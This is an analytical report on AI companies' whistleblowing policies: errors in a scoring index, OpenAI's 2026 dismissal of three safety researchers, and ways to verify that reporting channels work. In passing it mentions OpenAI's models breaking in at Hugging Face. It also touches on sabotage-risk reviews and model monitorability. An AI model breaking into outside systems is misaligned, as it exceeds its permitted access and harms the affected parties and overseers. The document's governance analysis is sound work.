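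OpenAI's 2026 score is too high on two items and too low on two others. It got 10 for acknowledging reports within seven days and 10 for giving feedback within three months, but the January policy sets those deadlines only for misconduct, not for safety concerns. These two items added 0.8 to OpenAI's total, more than its whole gain since the Winter edition. It got 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, even though under the policy follow-up questions go through the anonymous line. It also got 0 for protecting reports to outside AI safety bodies and regulators, although the policy protects reports to government, including safety reports to California's Attorney General. Removing the credit for the deadlines would give OpenAI 4.6, just below Meta. Keeping that credit and giving full marks for the other two items would give it 6.1, ahead of every other company.

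The July 2025 sheet also contains errors. Its row on listing prohibited forms of retaliation gives ISO 37002 a 0 and Zhipu a 4, which makes no sense for an international standard and a company that had published nothing. The correct scores can be calculated from the group averages. OpenAI's average of 4 across seven items requires a total of 28, and its other six scores add up to 23, so the missing score must be 5, not the printed 2. The same calculation gives 4 for xAI, 0 for Zhipu and 9 for ISO 37002. An extra 2 seems to have pushed the rest of the row one column to the right. The averages were correct, so the error did not affect any overall scores.

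An error in the 2026 edition puts Google below Anthropic. Google scored 10 on all four AI-specific items, but the sheet gives its average as 9, which was the correct figure in the Winter edition. With the correct average, Google's overall score is 5.8 instead of 5.6, ahead of Anthropic's 5.7. Two of xAI's group averages also match the previous edition instead of the new item scores, so the institute probably forgot to update these averages. Mistral's 0.5 should be 0.1 if its item scores are right.

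The order of the top three companies means very little. If all 29 items counted equally, Google would have 171 points out of 290, Anthropic 170 and OpenAI 169.

### Whether to reduce a policy to a number

Stein-Perlman wrote on AI Lab Watch that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers", and Hatfield-Dodds asked him why, then, it had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and conveyed real information. One of the site's designers added that the numbers help people find the interesting parts of a long text. Another reader of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* called it silly to score companies by guesswork and asked what 100 per cent, or 37 per cent, was supposed to mean.

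Each of the 29 items describes something a good policy would contain, which partly answers that objection. The items also show what is missing across the industry. In 2026, no company scored any points for monitoring for retaliation in the year after a case closes, or for having its system independently certified. A compliance officer could take that list to a board meeting. Getting the same information from OpenAI's thirteen pages and Anthropic's separate policy would take longer.

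The overall score is much less useful. OpenAI's rose by 1.2 although its policy stayed the same, and Google's rose by 0.7 although it reported no changes, so a gap of less than about a point between two companies means little. Readers can use the index to separate Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and perhaps Meta from the companies that have disclosed almost nothing, but not to rank the leaders. Broad bands would show this better than scores with a decimal place.

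A serious defect may also not show in an average. No item covers whether Anthropic's policy protects reports that fall outside any statute, and the company got 10 for prohibiting retaliation and 10 for protecting reports about breaches of its safety framework. No item covers OpenAI's weaker track for safety concerns either, and the deadlines on its misconduct track raised its score. Someone deciding whether to report a skipped test would learn more from these two details than from the difference between scores of 5.4 and 5.7.

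Scores can also affect what companies do. A low score may persuade a company to add an appeal process, which would help its staff, or just to tick more boxes in the next survey, which takes little effort. PRI, the investor network, warns investors and companies not to treat whistleblowing as a box-ticking exercise or assume that meeting certain criteria guarantees the right culture. Marie Terracol (2025), in *Organisations that hear their people earn their trust*, writes that even the best policies can fail if nobody trusts them enough to use them. Norwell would do very well on the 29 items even though it ignored Ines's report, while Tarrant, which acted on the same report, would score zero.

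## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, read against its policy

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. Because OpenAI's whistleblowing policy is public, outsiders can compare its wording with each side's allegations. Outsiders could not do so in as much detail for a similar dispute at Google or Meta.

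### What happened

The Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October that three safety researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. It later named them, citing anonymous sources. OpenAI said the researchers had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

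Two of the three, Korbak and Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to audit the incident independently. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. Balesni was also trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models monitorable. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

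On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They say they acted "within the working norms of the time" and deny being the source of a September article in The Information about the design of OpenAI's Astra model.

OpenAI replied the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the specific reasons.

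Other reports were more specific. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes suspected leaks of model designs to an outside expert through the messaging app Signal. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

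On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers", which assumes part of what is in dispute. They asked for a reply by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one.

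### Three people, three explanations

OpenAI's public statements treat the researchers alike, but the three describe different reasons for their dismissals.

| | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer | Closest entry in OpenAI's list of misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | "Unauthorized disclosure to third parties" |
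| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details before sharing materials and checked in with his managers | "Unauthorized disclosure to third parties" |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and IT failed to remove it when she asked | "Improper system access" |

Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason orally, and the company has not publicly confirmed any of the three explanations.

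Wang says that she opened a sensitive email by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. On that account, her case has little to do with whistleblowing or evaluators. If that is all that happened, dismissal was a harsh response, and it would teach other employees to keep quiet about their own mistakes. But OpenAI alleges a pattern of violations, so it may have had other grounds. The policy does not explain how OpenAI treats people who report themselves.

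Discussing work on a private Signal account could fall under two more entries on OpenAI's list of misconduct, even if no secret left the company. The list includes "using non-approved communication channels" under business records and unauthorised "alternative communication channels" under security. This may be the easiest breach for OpenAI to prove. Plenty of other staff might have committed it too, so it matters whether OpenAI usually dismisses people for it.

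### Whether an evaluator is an "outside authority"

OpenAI's policy protects good-faith reports to outside authorities, but it names only public bodies and describes such authorities generally as agencies and governmental bodies. METR and Redwood are private organisations with no legal power to receive reports.

A message to METR or Greenblatt is very unlikely to count as a protected external report. A lawyer for the researchers could argue that others might qualify because the policy says outside authorities "include" the bodies it lists. That argument is difficult to make because OpenAI's appendix for the European Union groups civil society organisations with the media, as examples of public disclosure that the law may protect only in limited circumstances.

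This does not show that the researchers committed misconduct. The policy prohibits *unauthorised* disclosure, and OpenAI itself had brought METR in. As METR's technical contact, Korbak almost certainly had to tell it things that other outsiders didn't know. He could still have broken the rules by telling METR more than OpenAI had approved, or by using an unapproved channel.

The Raising Concerns Policy does not specify who may authorise a disclosure to an evaluator, or how. It refers staff to employee handbooks and other company policies, which OpenAI does not appear to have published. OpenAI calls its rules on sensitive information "clear", but Korbak and colleagues say that internal policies "were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. Outsiders cannot tell which description is right without seeing the rules in force that summer.

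The chats with Greenblatt are harder for the researchers to defend than Korbak's work with METR, unless OpenAI had an arrangement with Redwood that covered the subjects they discussed. Balesni's defence is that he discussed his cross-company work with board members and senior executives and understood that they supported it. Their support for the project would not necessarily have authorised him to share every document that he did.

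The policy does not mention evaluators, and this omission would matter even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three researchers. Suppose Ines is OpenAI's contact for METR and discovers that a colleague removed the most alarming logs from the files sent to METR. The policy protects her if she tells Compliance or the Attorney General. If she sends the missing logs to METR, she has probably made an unauthorised disclosure, even though METR is the organisation being misled and could use the logs immediately. OpenAI could fix this by naming the evaluators it works with and stating what employees who believe an evaluation is incomplete may tell them.

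### The White House accord

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence two days before the dismissals. One of the accord's four commitments was that companies would partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary that AIWI's founder Koch wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argues that OpenAI contradicted itself by promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissing people for allegedly doing so.

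The contradiction is weaker than it sounds. The company made the commitment, and it can work with an evaluator while still deciding which employees may send the evaluator which files. President Trump described the accord as "morally binding", so an employee could probably not rely on it in court. The conduct OpenAI investigated also presumably took place before Brockman signed.

The accord weakens any suggestion that frequent contact with evaluators is suspicious in itself. On 12 September, Altman had called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. A company that wants this should expect its safety staff to talk to evaluators often and in detail. If OpenAI told Balesni that he was "speaking too much" to safety organisations, it needs to explain what he disclosed, because how much he talked is a poor reason to dismiss him.

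### Whether any of the three had raised a concern

A claim of retaliation under the policy would be easier to make if one of the three had raised a concern.

In their letter, Korbak and colleagues do not mention a report to Compliance, the Integrity Line or a government agency. They also do not identify a particular warning for which they believe OpenAI punished them. Nothing public shows that any of them made such a report, though they may have left it out of the letter to keep it confidential.

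The researchers may not have needed to file formal reports to be covered by OpenAI's promise against retaliation, which is not limited to such reports. OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary work discussions first. If Balesni told executives that new models were becoming too hard to monitor, he raised a safety concern in the way the policy recommends. He would still have to show that OpenAI dismissed him for raising it.

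According to Constantin, the House letter describes a warning of this kind, in which two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives defended the speed of the testing by pointing to release deadlines. If either employee was among the three dismissed researchers, a claim of retaliation would be much stronger.

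The policy also forbids retaliation for "participating in an investigation", and Korbak and Balesni had both participated in one. The clause probably refers to investigations of reports made under the policy, since those are the only ones the document describes. But it isn't expressly limited to them, and an employee's lawyer would cite it.

The policy excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from retaliation, but this does little to help OpenAI. The company has accused the researchers of misconduct, not poor work, and the policy's first example of retaliation is an attempt to terminate someone's employment. OpenAI's real defence is that it dismissed them for how they handled information and would have done so even if they had never raised a concern.

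### The best case for each side

In OpenAI's defense, the policy protects people who raise concerns, not every exchange about safety. The company has valuable model designs to protect, and Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. If safety staff discussed unreleased models with an outside researcher in self-deleting messages, OpenAI could not check what they had revealed, and could reasonably lose trust in them without proving a leak. The policy gives staff several ways to report a danger, and nothing public shows that the three used a formal one. OpenAI may also be withholding details to protect its secrets or the researchers' privacy.

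The inference from disappearing messages is the weakest part of this case. Someone wanted the conversation deleted, but people also use the setting for ordinary privacy, and we can't tell from the setting what they wrote.

The researchers can argue that OpenAI had authorised the contact by making it part of their jobs. Korbak spoke to the evaluator OpenAI had assigned him to, and Balesni worked with other companies with the knowledge of senior people. The reasons they say they heard in private concerned their dealings with safety organisations, while in public OpenAI has referred only to the handling of information. The policy promises investigations that are "fair to complainants and subjects", with interviews of the people involved. Yet the three say that nobody ever raised with them a rumoured allegation about a board-level memo. (The memo may have played no part in the decision.)

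The three researchers' case lacks a reported concern. Wang wrote that the message to colleagues was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". The dismissals may well frighten colleagues, but the policy's definition requires that OpenAI either acted because someone used the policy or intended to discourage people from raising concerns, and colleagues' fear does not prove either.

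On the public evidence, the policy supports neither the conclusion that OpenAI retaliated nor the conclusion that it treated the three fairly. Four kinds of evidence would go a long way towards settling the matter:

- the written rules on contact with evaluators and other safety groups that applied at the time;
- what the researchers actually disclosed, and who had approved it;
- any concern they had raised, and whether the people who dismissed them knew about it;
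- how OpenAI treated other staff who used Signal or shared similar material.

OpenAI holds most of this evidence and could show much of it to an independent lawyer or a congressional committee without making any model secrets public.

### Whether OpenAI has clarified its policy

OpenAI does not appear to have revised the Raising Concerns Policy since the dismissals, or published separate rules on what staff may tell evaluators. Korbak and colleagues asked it to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". The House Democrats asked more broadly for a promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. OpenAI could reasonably refuse an unlimited promise, since safety information can include details that would help someone steal or misuse a model.

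The researchers' request is easier to meet, and OpenAI could grant it without conceding anything about the dismissals. By saying that the dismissals were not about speaking out, OpenAI tells the remaining staff that they may still raise concerns, but it doesn't tell the next employee assigned to METR what they may say.

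## Whether outsiders can verify that a policy works

OpenAI holds most of the records that would settle the dispute over its three dismissed researchers. Outsiders also lack the records to judge whether a company's whistleblowing channel works in routine cases. They can read two policies, but only people inside the companies know what was reported, how it was investigated and what happened to the careers of those who reported it.

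The table lists five kinds of evidence, ordered from most to least dependent on the company's word. Policy text comes first because it is only the company's promise about how it will act.

| Evidence | What it could show | Who has produced it for an AI company | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text | What the company promises and what it leaves out | OpenAI and Anthropic | The company may not keep its promises |
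| Company statements | Practices missing from the text, such as who can start an investigation | Most leading developers, in survey answers or on web pages | Outsiders cannot compare the answer with the practice |
| Usage figures | Whether anyone uses the channel, and what happens next | Anthropic, once, for one kind of report | A low number has several explanations |
| Staff surveys | Whether staff know about the channel and trust it | AIWI, without a sample size | The respondents may be untypical, or the questions leading |
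| Outside audit | Whether the case files match the policy | Apparently nobody | The company may choose the auditor and limit what it sees |

A company's statement can be wrong even if the company is honest. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives an example. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, checked Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the models' written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Survey answers about whistleblowing seldom get this kind of follow-up. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* similarly finds Anthropic's newer safety documents valuable but still largely dependent on "self-reporting".

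News reports and lawsuits do not depend on the company's word, but they can arrive very late. The Future of Life Institute lists a former Google Cloud director who says that his supervisor blacklisted him after he reported the supervisor's misconduct. He resigned in February 2024 and filed his complaint in November 2025, so a search of court cases between those dates would have found nothing about him. The public record also leaves out the channel's successes, because journalists are unlikely to meet people whose companies fixed the problem. Transformer's reporter, who has worked extensively with whistleblowers, writes that almost all of them had tried an official channel and failed before they approached the media.

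### The one figure Anthropic has released

During its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the sabotage report or the documents it relied on, such as the published safety assessment of Opus 4. Anthropic answered that its whistleblowing policies applied to the report, and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage risks or the measures against them. METR published this answer on 28 October 2025.

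Anthropic's answer of zero is narrower than the question. It would still be true if someone had reported a misleading biological weapons test in the Opus 4 assessment, or had raised a concern about sabotage under Anthropic's broader, unpublished policy. There may have been no such reports, but Anthropic did not say so. The answer also gives no starting date, so readers cannot calculate an annual rate from it.

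METR did try to check some of Anthropic's other answers. It asked the company to confirm a list of technical assumptions and to let employees see its responses, then asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had managed to interview one employee and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies. The method was sensible, but one interview is a very small test. The list also did not include whistleblowing, so the zero appears to rest on Anthropic's word alone.

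METR also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, to make claims of "not finding any concerning incidents" more convincing. This advice was about model behaviour, but it applies equally well to staff reports. A company that says it has received no reports should also show how hard it tried to hear about problems.

Anthropic does not appear to have released another figure since. The table of contents of its February *Risk Report* (2026) includes reporting mechanisms for outside users but has no heading for reports by staff. The company's RSP page gives the dates of policy updates but no usage figures, and the current RSP does not commit Anthropic to publishing any.

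### What insiders have told AIWI

No frontier AI company had published evidence on how well its whistleblowing training worked, so AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of these companies. It found that "a large share" of them did not know about their company's internal system or did not understand it. AIWI also says its research suggests that AI employees suspect reporting would achieve nothing, or even that the channel might be a trap that would make their working lives harder. It illustrates this with quotations from an anonymous survey.

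AIWI does not state how many people it interviewed or surveyed, so "a large share" could mean six people out of ten or sixty out of a hundred. It also does not state how it found them, which companies they worked for or when they answered. People who talk to a group that supports whistleblowers may be more worried than their colleagues. They may also be better informed, in which case AIWI would have underestimated the confusion. The findings show only that some insiders did not understand or trust their company's system, so they cannot be used to compare OpenAI with Anthropic or to make an estimate for the industry.

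A company could survey its staff more reliably, since it has a list of them and can draw a random sample. But company surveys can mislead too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises Anthropic's use of a staff survey about its models. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the questions' framing and lack of detail.

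An engineer who doesn't trust the company's whistleblowing hotline has little reason to trust a company survey about it. An outside organisation would therefore have to collect the answers and keep them from management. It should also publish the questions and the response rate, because the most frightened employees may not reply.

### What the Level 2 measures can show

At Level 2, AIWI wants companies to publish results as well as rules. Its examples include several measures that are easy to misread alone.

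**Reports received and resolved.** The number of reports received shows whether anyone uses the channel, though AIWI warns that a low number is not necessarily good. "Resolved" often means only that the company has closed the case. Norwell would count Ines's report as resolved in week eleven, although nobody ran the missing tests. AIWI also asks for summaries of outcomes and fixes, which would be much more informative. A line such as "we upheld two reports and repeated one safety test" would be enough.

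AIWI considers the share of reports that are anonymous a sign of how far staff trust the system, but readers also need the total number of reports to interpret it. Suppose Norwell receives ten reports one year, two of them anonymous, and sixteen the next year, eight of them anonymous. The anonymous share has risen from 20 to 50 per cent, but eight people gave their names in each year. It is more likely that a better anonymous line attracted people who would otherwise have stayed silent than that trust collapsed.

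Someone whose company punished her for using its whistleblowing channel may not want to use it again to complain, so the number of retaliation complaints could be lowest where retaliation is worst.

AIWI suggests publishing the percentage of people who "left" the company after reporting. This would count someone like Ines if she lost the interesting work and eventually resigned, even if she never complained of retaliation. But the percentage has to be compared with ordinary turnover. If 15 per cent of Norwell's staff leave each year, about 28 per cent will leave over two years. Among twelve people who reported, three or four departures would be normal, while nine would be alarming. Norwell could not include people whose names it never learned in the percentage.

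**Satisfaction and appeals.** A person whose report the company rejected will probably be less satisfied, even if the investigation was fair. Norwell should therefore ask about the process separately from the result, and publish the answers for upheld and rejected reports separately. It can ask anonymous reporters through a two-way hotline. AIWI also asks for appeal rates, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have none to publish because their published policies don't provide for appeals.

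**Awareness, understanding and trust.** A company could ask a random sample of staff where they would report a skipped test, and count the correct answers. This is probably the easiest measure to collect and the least sensitive to publish. The company would have to ask about trust separately, because an employee may know where the hotline is and not intend to use it.

Companies in other industries already publish some of this. Microsoft releases annual statistics on internal whistleblowing, according to the Future of Life Institute. In the 2024 Dutch study of 70 companies, which AIWI cites, 54 per cent published statistics about whistleblowing cases, most of them in the annual report. The study relied on public documents, but that matters less here than it did for Google's ranking, since published statistics are public anyway. However, the 54 per cent may include companies that publish only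 a total, so it is a precedent for releasing figures but not for everything at Level 2.

### Why a year without reports proves little

Suppose Norwell announces that its safety channel received no reports last year. There are at least three possible explanations: staff trust the channel but nothing came up, staff saw problems and kept quiet, or the company had no problems to report.

A year without reports is weak evidence of whether a policy works, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a trusted channel at a company like Norwell would receive an average of three reports a year, and distrust would cut this to one. If reports arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of receiving none in a year is e⁻ʳ, where r is the average number per year and e is about 2.718. That chance is about 5 per cent for the trusted channel and 37 per cent for the distrusted one. It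 would be 100 per cent if there were no problems to report and nobody reported one by mistake.

If a reader starts out thinking that the three explanations are equally likely, then after hearing about the zero she should give about 71 per cent to there being no problems, 26 per cent to distrust and 4 per cent to a trusted channel in a quiet year. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) The probability of distrust has fallen only a little, from one in three to about one in four, and this is no reason to think that the channel works. A working channel that people would normally use is now the least likely explanation.

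More years without reports would help outsiders distinguish a lack of problems from distrust of the reporting channel only if a distrusted channel would still receive a few reports. If distrust kept everyone from reporting, outsiders could not tell the two apart even after ten years.

A better way to distinguish between the explanations is for an outsider to survey staff anonymously on whether they saw anything last year that they thought someone should report, and whether they reported it.

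| Explanation | Chance of no reports | What the survey should find |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted channel, quiet year | 5% | Almost nobody saw a problem |
| Distrusted channel | 37% | Some people saw problems and did not report them |
| No problems to report | 100% | Almost nobody saw a problem |

The survey cannot distinguish the first explanation from the third, but neither is a reason for concern. It can reveal distrust if people answer honestly. Several people may have seen the same problem, so twelve "yes" answers may represent fewer than twelve problems. Some staff may have fixed a problem by talking to a colleague, so the survey should ask people why they did not use the channel.

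Another method is to take problems discovered in other ways and check whether anyone had reported them. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed a few instances where it had not met the letter of the first version of its RSP. For example, it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of other tests. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and credited its own review with finding them. It did not say whether any employee had noticed them first or had used the reporting channel. If staff had known about all of the lapses and reported none, asking them would have shown whether they distrusted the channel or just thought problems like a three-day delay were not worth reporting.

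### Test reports, audits and board updates

A company can test its hotline by submitting an invented report, much as Soltes did from outside. The test shows whether the line works, how soon someone answers and whether the report reaches the right person. It can't show whether the company retaliates, because there is no real employee to retaliate against. The test also takes up investigators' time, and it could harm a real person if the report accused one. A director or outside auditor should therefore agree on the scenario in advance and keep it secret from the people who handle reports.

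An auditor could go further by comparing a sample of case files with the policy, checking the dates and asking people who made reports what happened afterwards. AIWI offers companies free help finding suitable auditors.

Anthropic has come closest to making such a commitment. In its current RSP, it promises to commission a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it has followed the policy's "main procedural commitments". A reviewer could check several procedures in the RSP's clause on noncompliance reports, such as prompt investigation, a written record and quarterly updates to the board. But Anthropic does not specify which commitments are the main ones or promise to publish the review. The review will also focus on procedure and not on "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic promptly investigated Ines's report about the crashed biological weapons test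 without asking whether the investigator reached the right answer.

The quarterly updates help directors more than outsiders. SB 53 requires similar updates from large developers, but in both cases management prepares the information and the public doesn't see it. A board could change this by publishing one line a year stating how many updates it received and how many reports they covered.

The firm that runs the hotline could confirm part of that number. Navex, for example, operates Anthropic's hotline, so it should have its own record of how many reports came in. It could certify that total without revealing what any report was about. The total would leave out reports made by email or in person, but the developer could not quietly reduce it.

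### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators much closer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR would have access similar to that of employees and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not release all safety-relevant information, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It would therefore let outsiders examine the information and report their conclusions.

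The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) says that the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. The company cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

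In mid-November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work as embedded assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Neither company appears to have asked its evaluators to examine its whistleblowing system, although Anthropic's general description of embedded evaluation is broad enough to include it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can speak directly to employees and verify that a company is keeping its safety commitments, which in Anthropic's case include the RSP's promises to investigate reports and protect the people who make them. But Anthropic also says that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators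 should have access to or how they should report their findings, so it is unclear whether METR could insist on seeing the case files.

The removable information includes communications protected by attorney-client privilege, and this category could cause particular trouble. If Anthropic's lawyers investigated an employee's report, the company might be able to keep the details out of METR's publication. METR could object publicly, but readers would not learn what had happened to the employee.

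Embedded evaluators are in a good position to test a reporting channel because they will find problems themselves. For each problem, METR could ask which employees already knew about it, whether any of them had reported it, and what the company did. This would show far better than a count of reports whether employees have little to report or are afraid to speak up. It would not require a list of whistleblowers.

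Staff should not treat the evaluators as a reporting channel in the meantime. Anthropic's encouragement to share information should make it easier for an employee to show that a conversation with METR was authorised. Authorisation was in dispute in the OpenAI dismissals. But the encouragement is not a promise to protect her if the conversation embarrasses her manager, and METR has no power to reinstate her.

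Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too closely tied to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges was writing a month before Anthropic published its terms. The lack of a veto addresses part of the criticism, but six people is still a small team, and its access still depends on Anthropic.

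The social ties may matter more for whistleblowing than for testing models. Friendships don't change a model's test results, but an employee may hesitate to tell an evaluator about an executive if she has seen the two of them at lunch. METR could reduce this risk by using interviewers who don't know Anthropic's staff. Assessing a whistleblowing policy also requires different skills from testing models. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. An expert in dangerous capabilities may not know how to interview someone who fears for her job, so it would help to add an employment investigator to the team.

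### Confidentiality, small numbers and gaming

A company might reasonably fear that publishing figures would expose the people who report. If Norwell announced one report about safety testing, and only three people knew about the skipped tests, Ines's director would have a good idea whom to suspect. Norwell could avoid this by combining figures from several years, or by publishing a range such as "fewer than five" and leaving out the subject. An outside auditor could still see the exact number.

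Norwell would need to choose its rule for publishing the number of reports before it knew the number. A company may be happy to announce a zero, since it exposes nobody. But if it stays silent in other years, its silence reveals that there was a report. Anthropic's single answer to METR creates a mild version of this problem. If Anthropic answers the same question next year with "no comment", people will conclude that there was a report.

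Small numbers also make trends hard to read. If a company receives three reports in a year, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for its underlying annual rate runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. A rise from three reports to six could easily be chance, so it would be foolish to praise or criticise a company for it. Percentages are even harder to interpret, because with three reports, one person's decision to stay anonymous changes the anonymous share by 33 percentage points. Companies should therefore publish counts, and readers should wait for several years of them. A neutral body could also combine figures from several developers, which would give a clearer picture of the industry and make individuals harder to identify, but would hide differences between good and bad companies.

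The objection about gaming is harder to answer, because companies can change almost any of these figures without treating anyone better. A company that wants fewer reports can encourage staff to ask informal questions instead. Anthropic's policy does not count such questions as reports, so the number of reports could fall while just as many employees were worried. A company can also raise its number of reports by counting every question about expenses, or raise its resolution rate by closing cases early.

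Fixed definitions would prevent some of this, particularly if companies published separate figures for informal questions and formal reports, and for safety concerns and complaints about harassment or expenses. Using several measures together would prevent more, since a company that closes cases early should see satisfaction fall among the people who reported. But the company could also choose whom to survey, so an outsider has to check at least a sample of the files and speak to some of those people.
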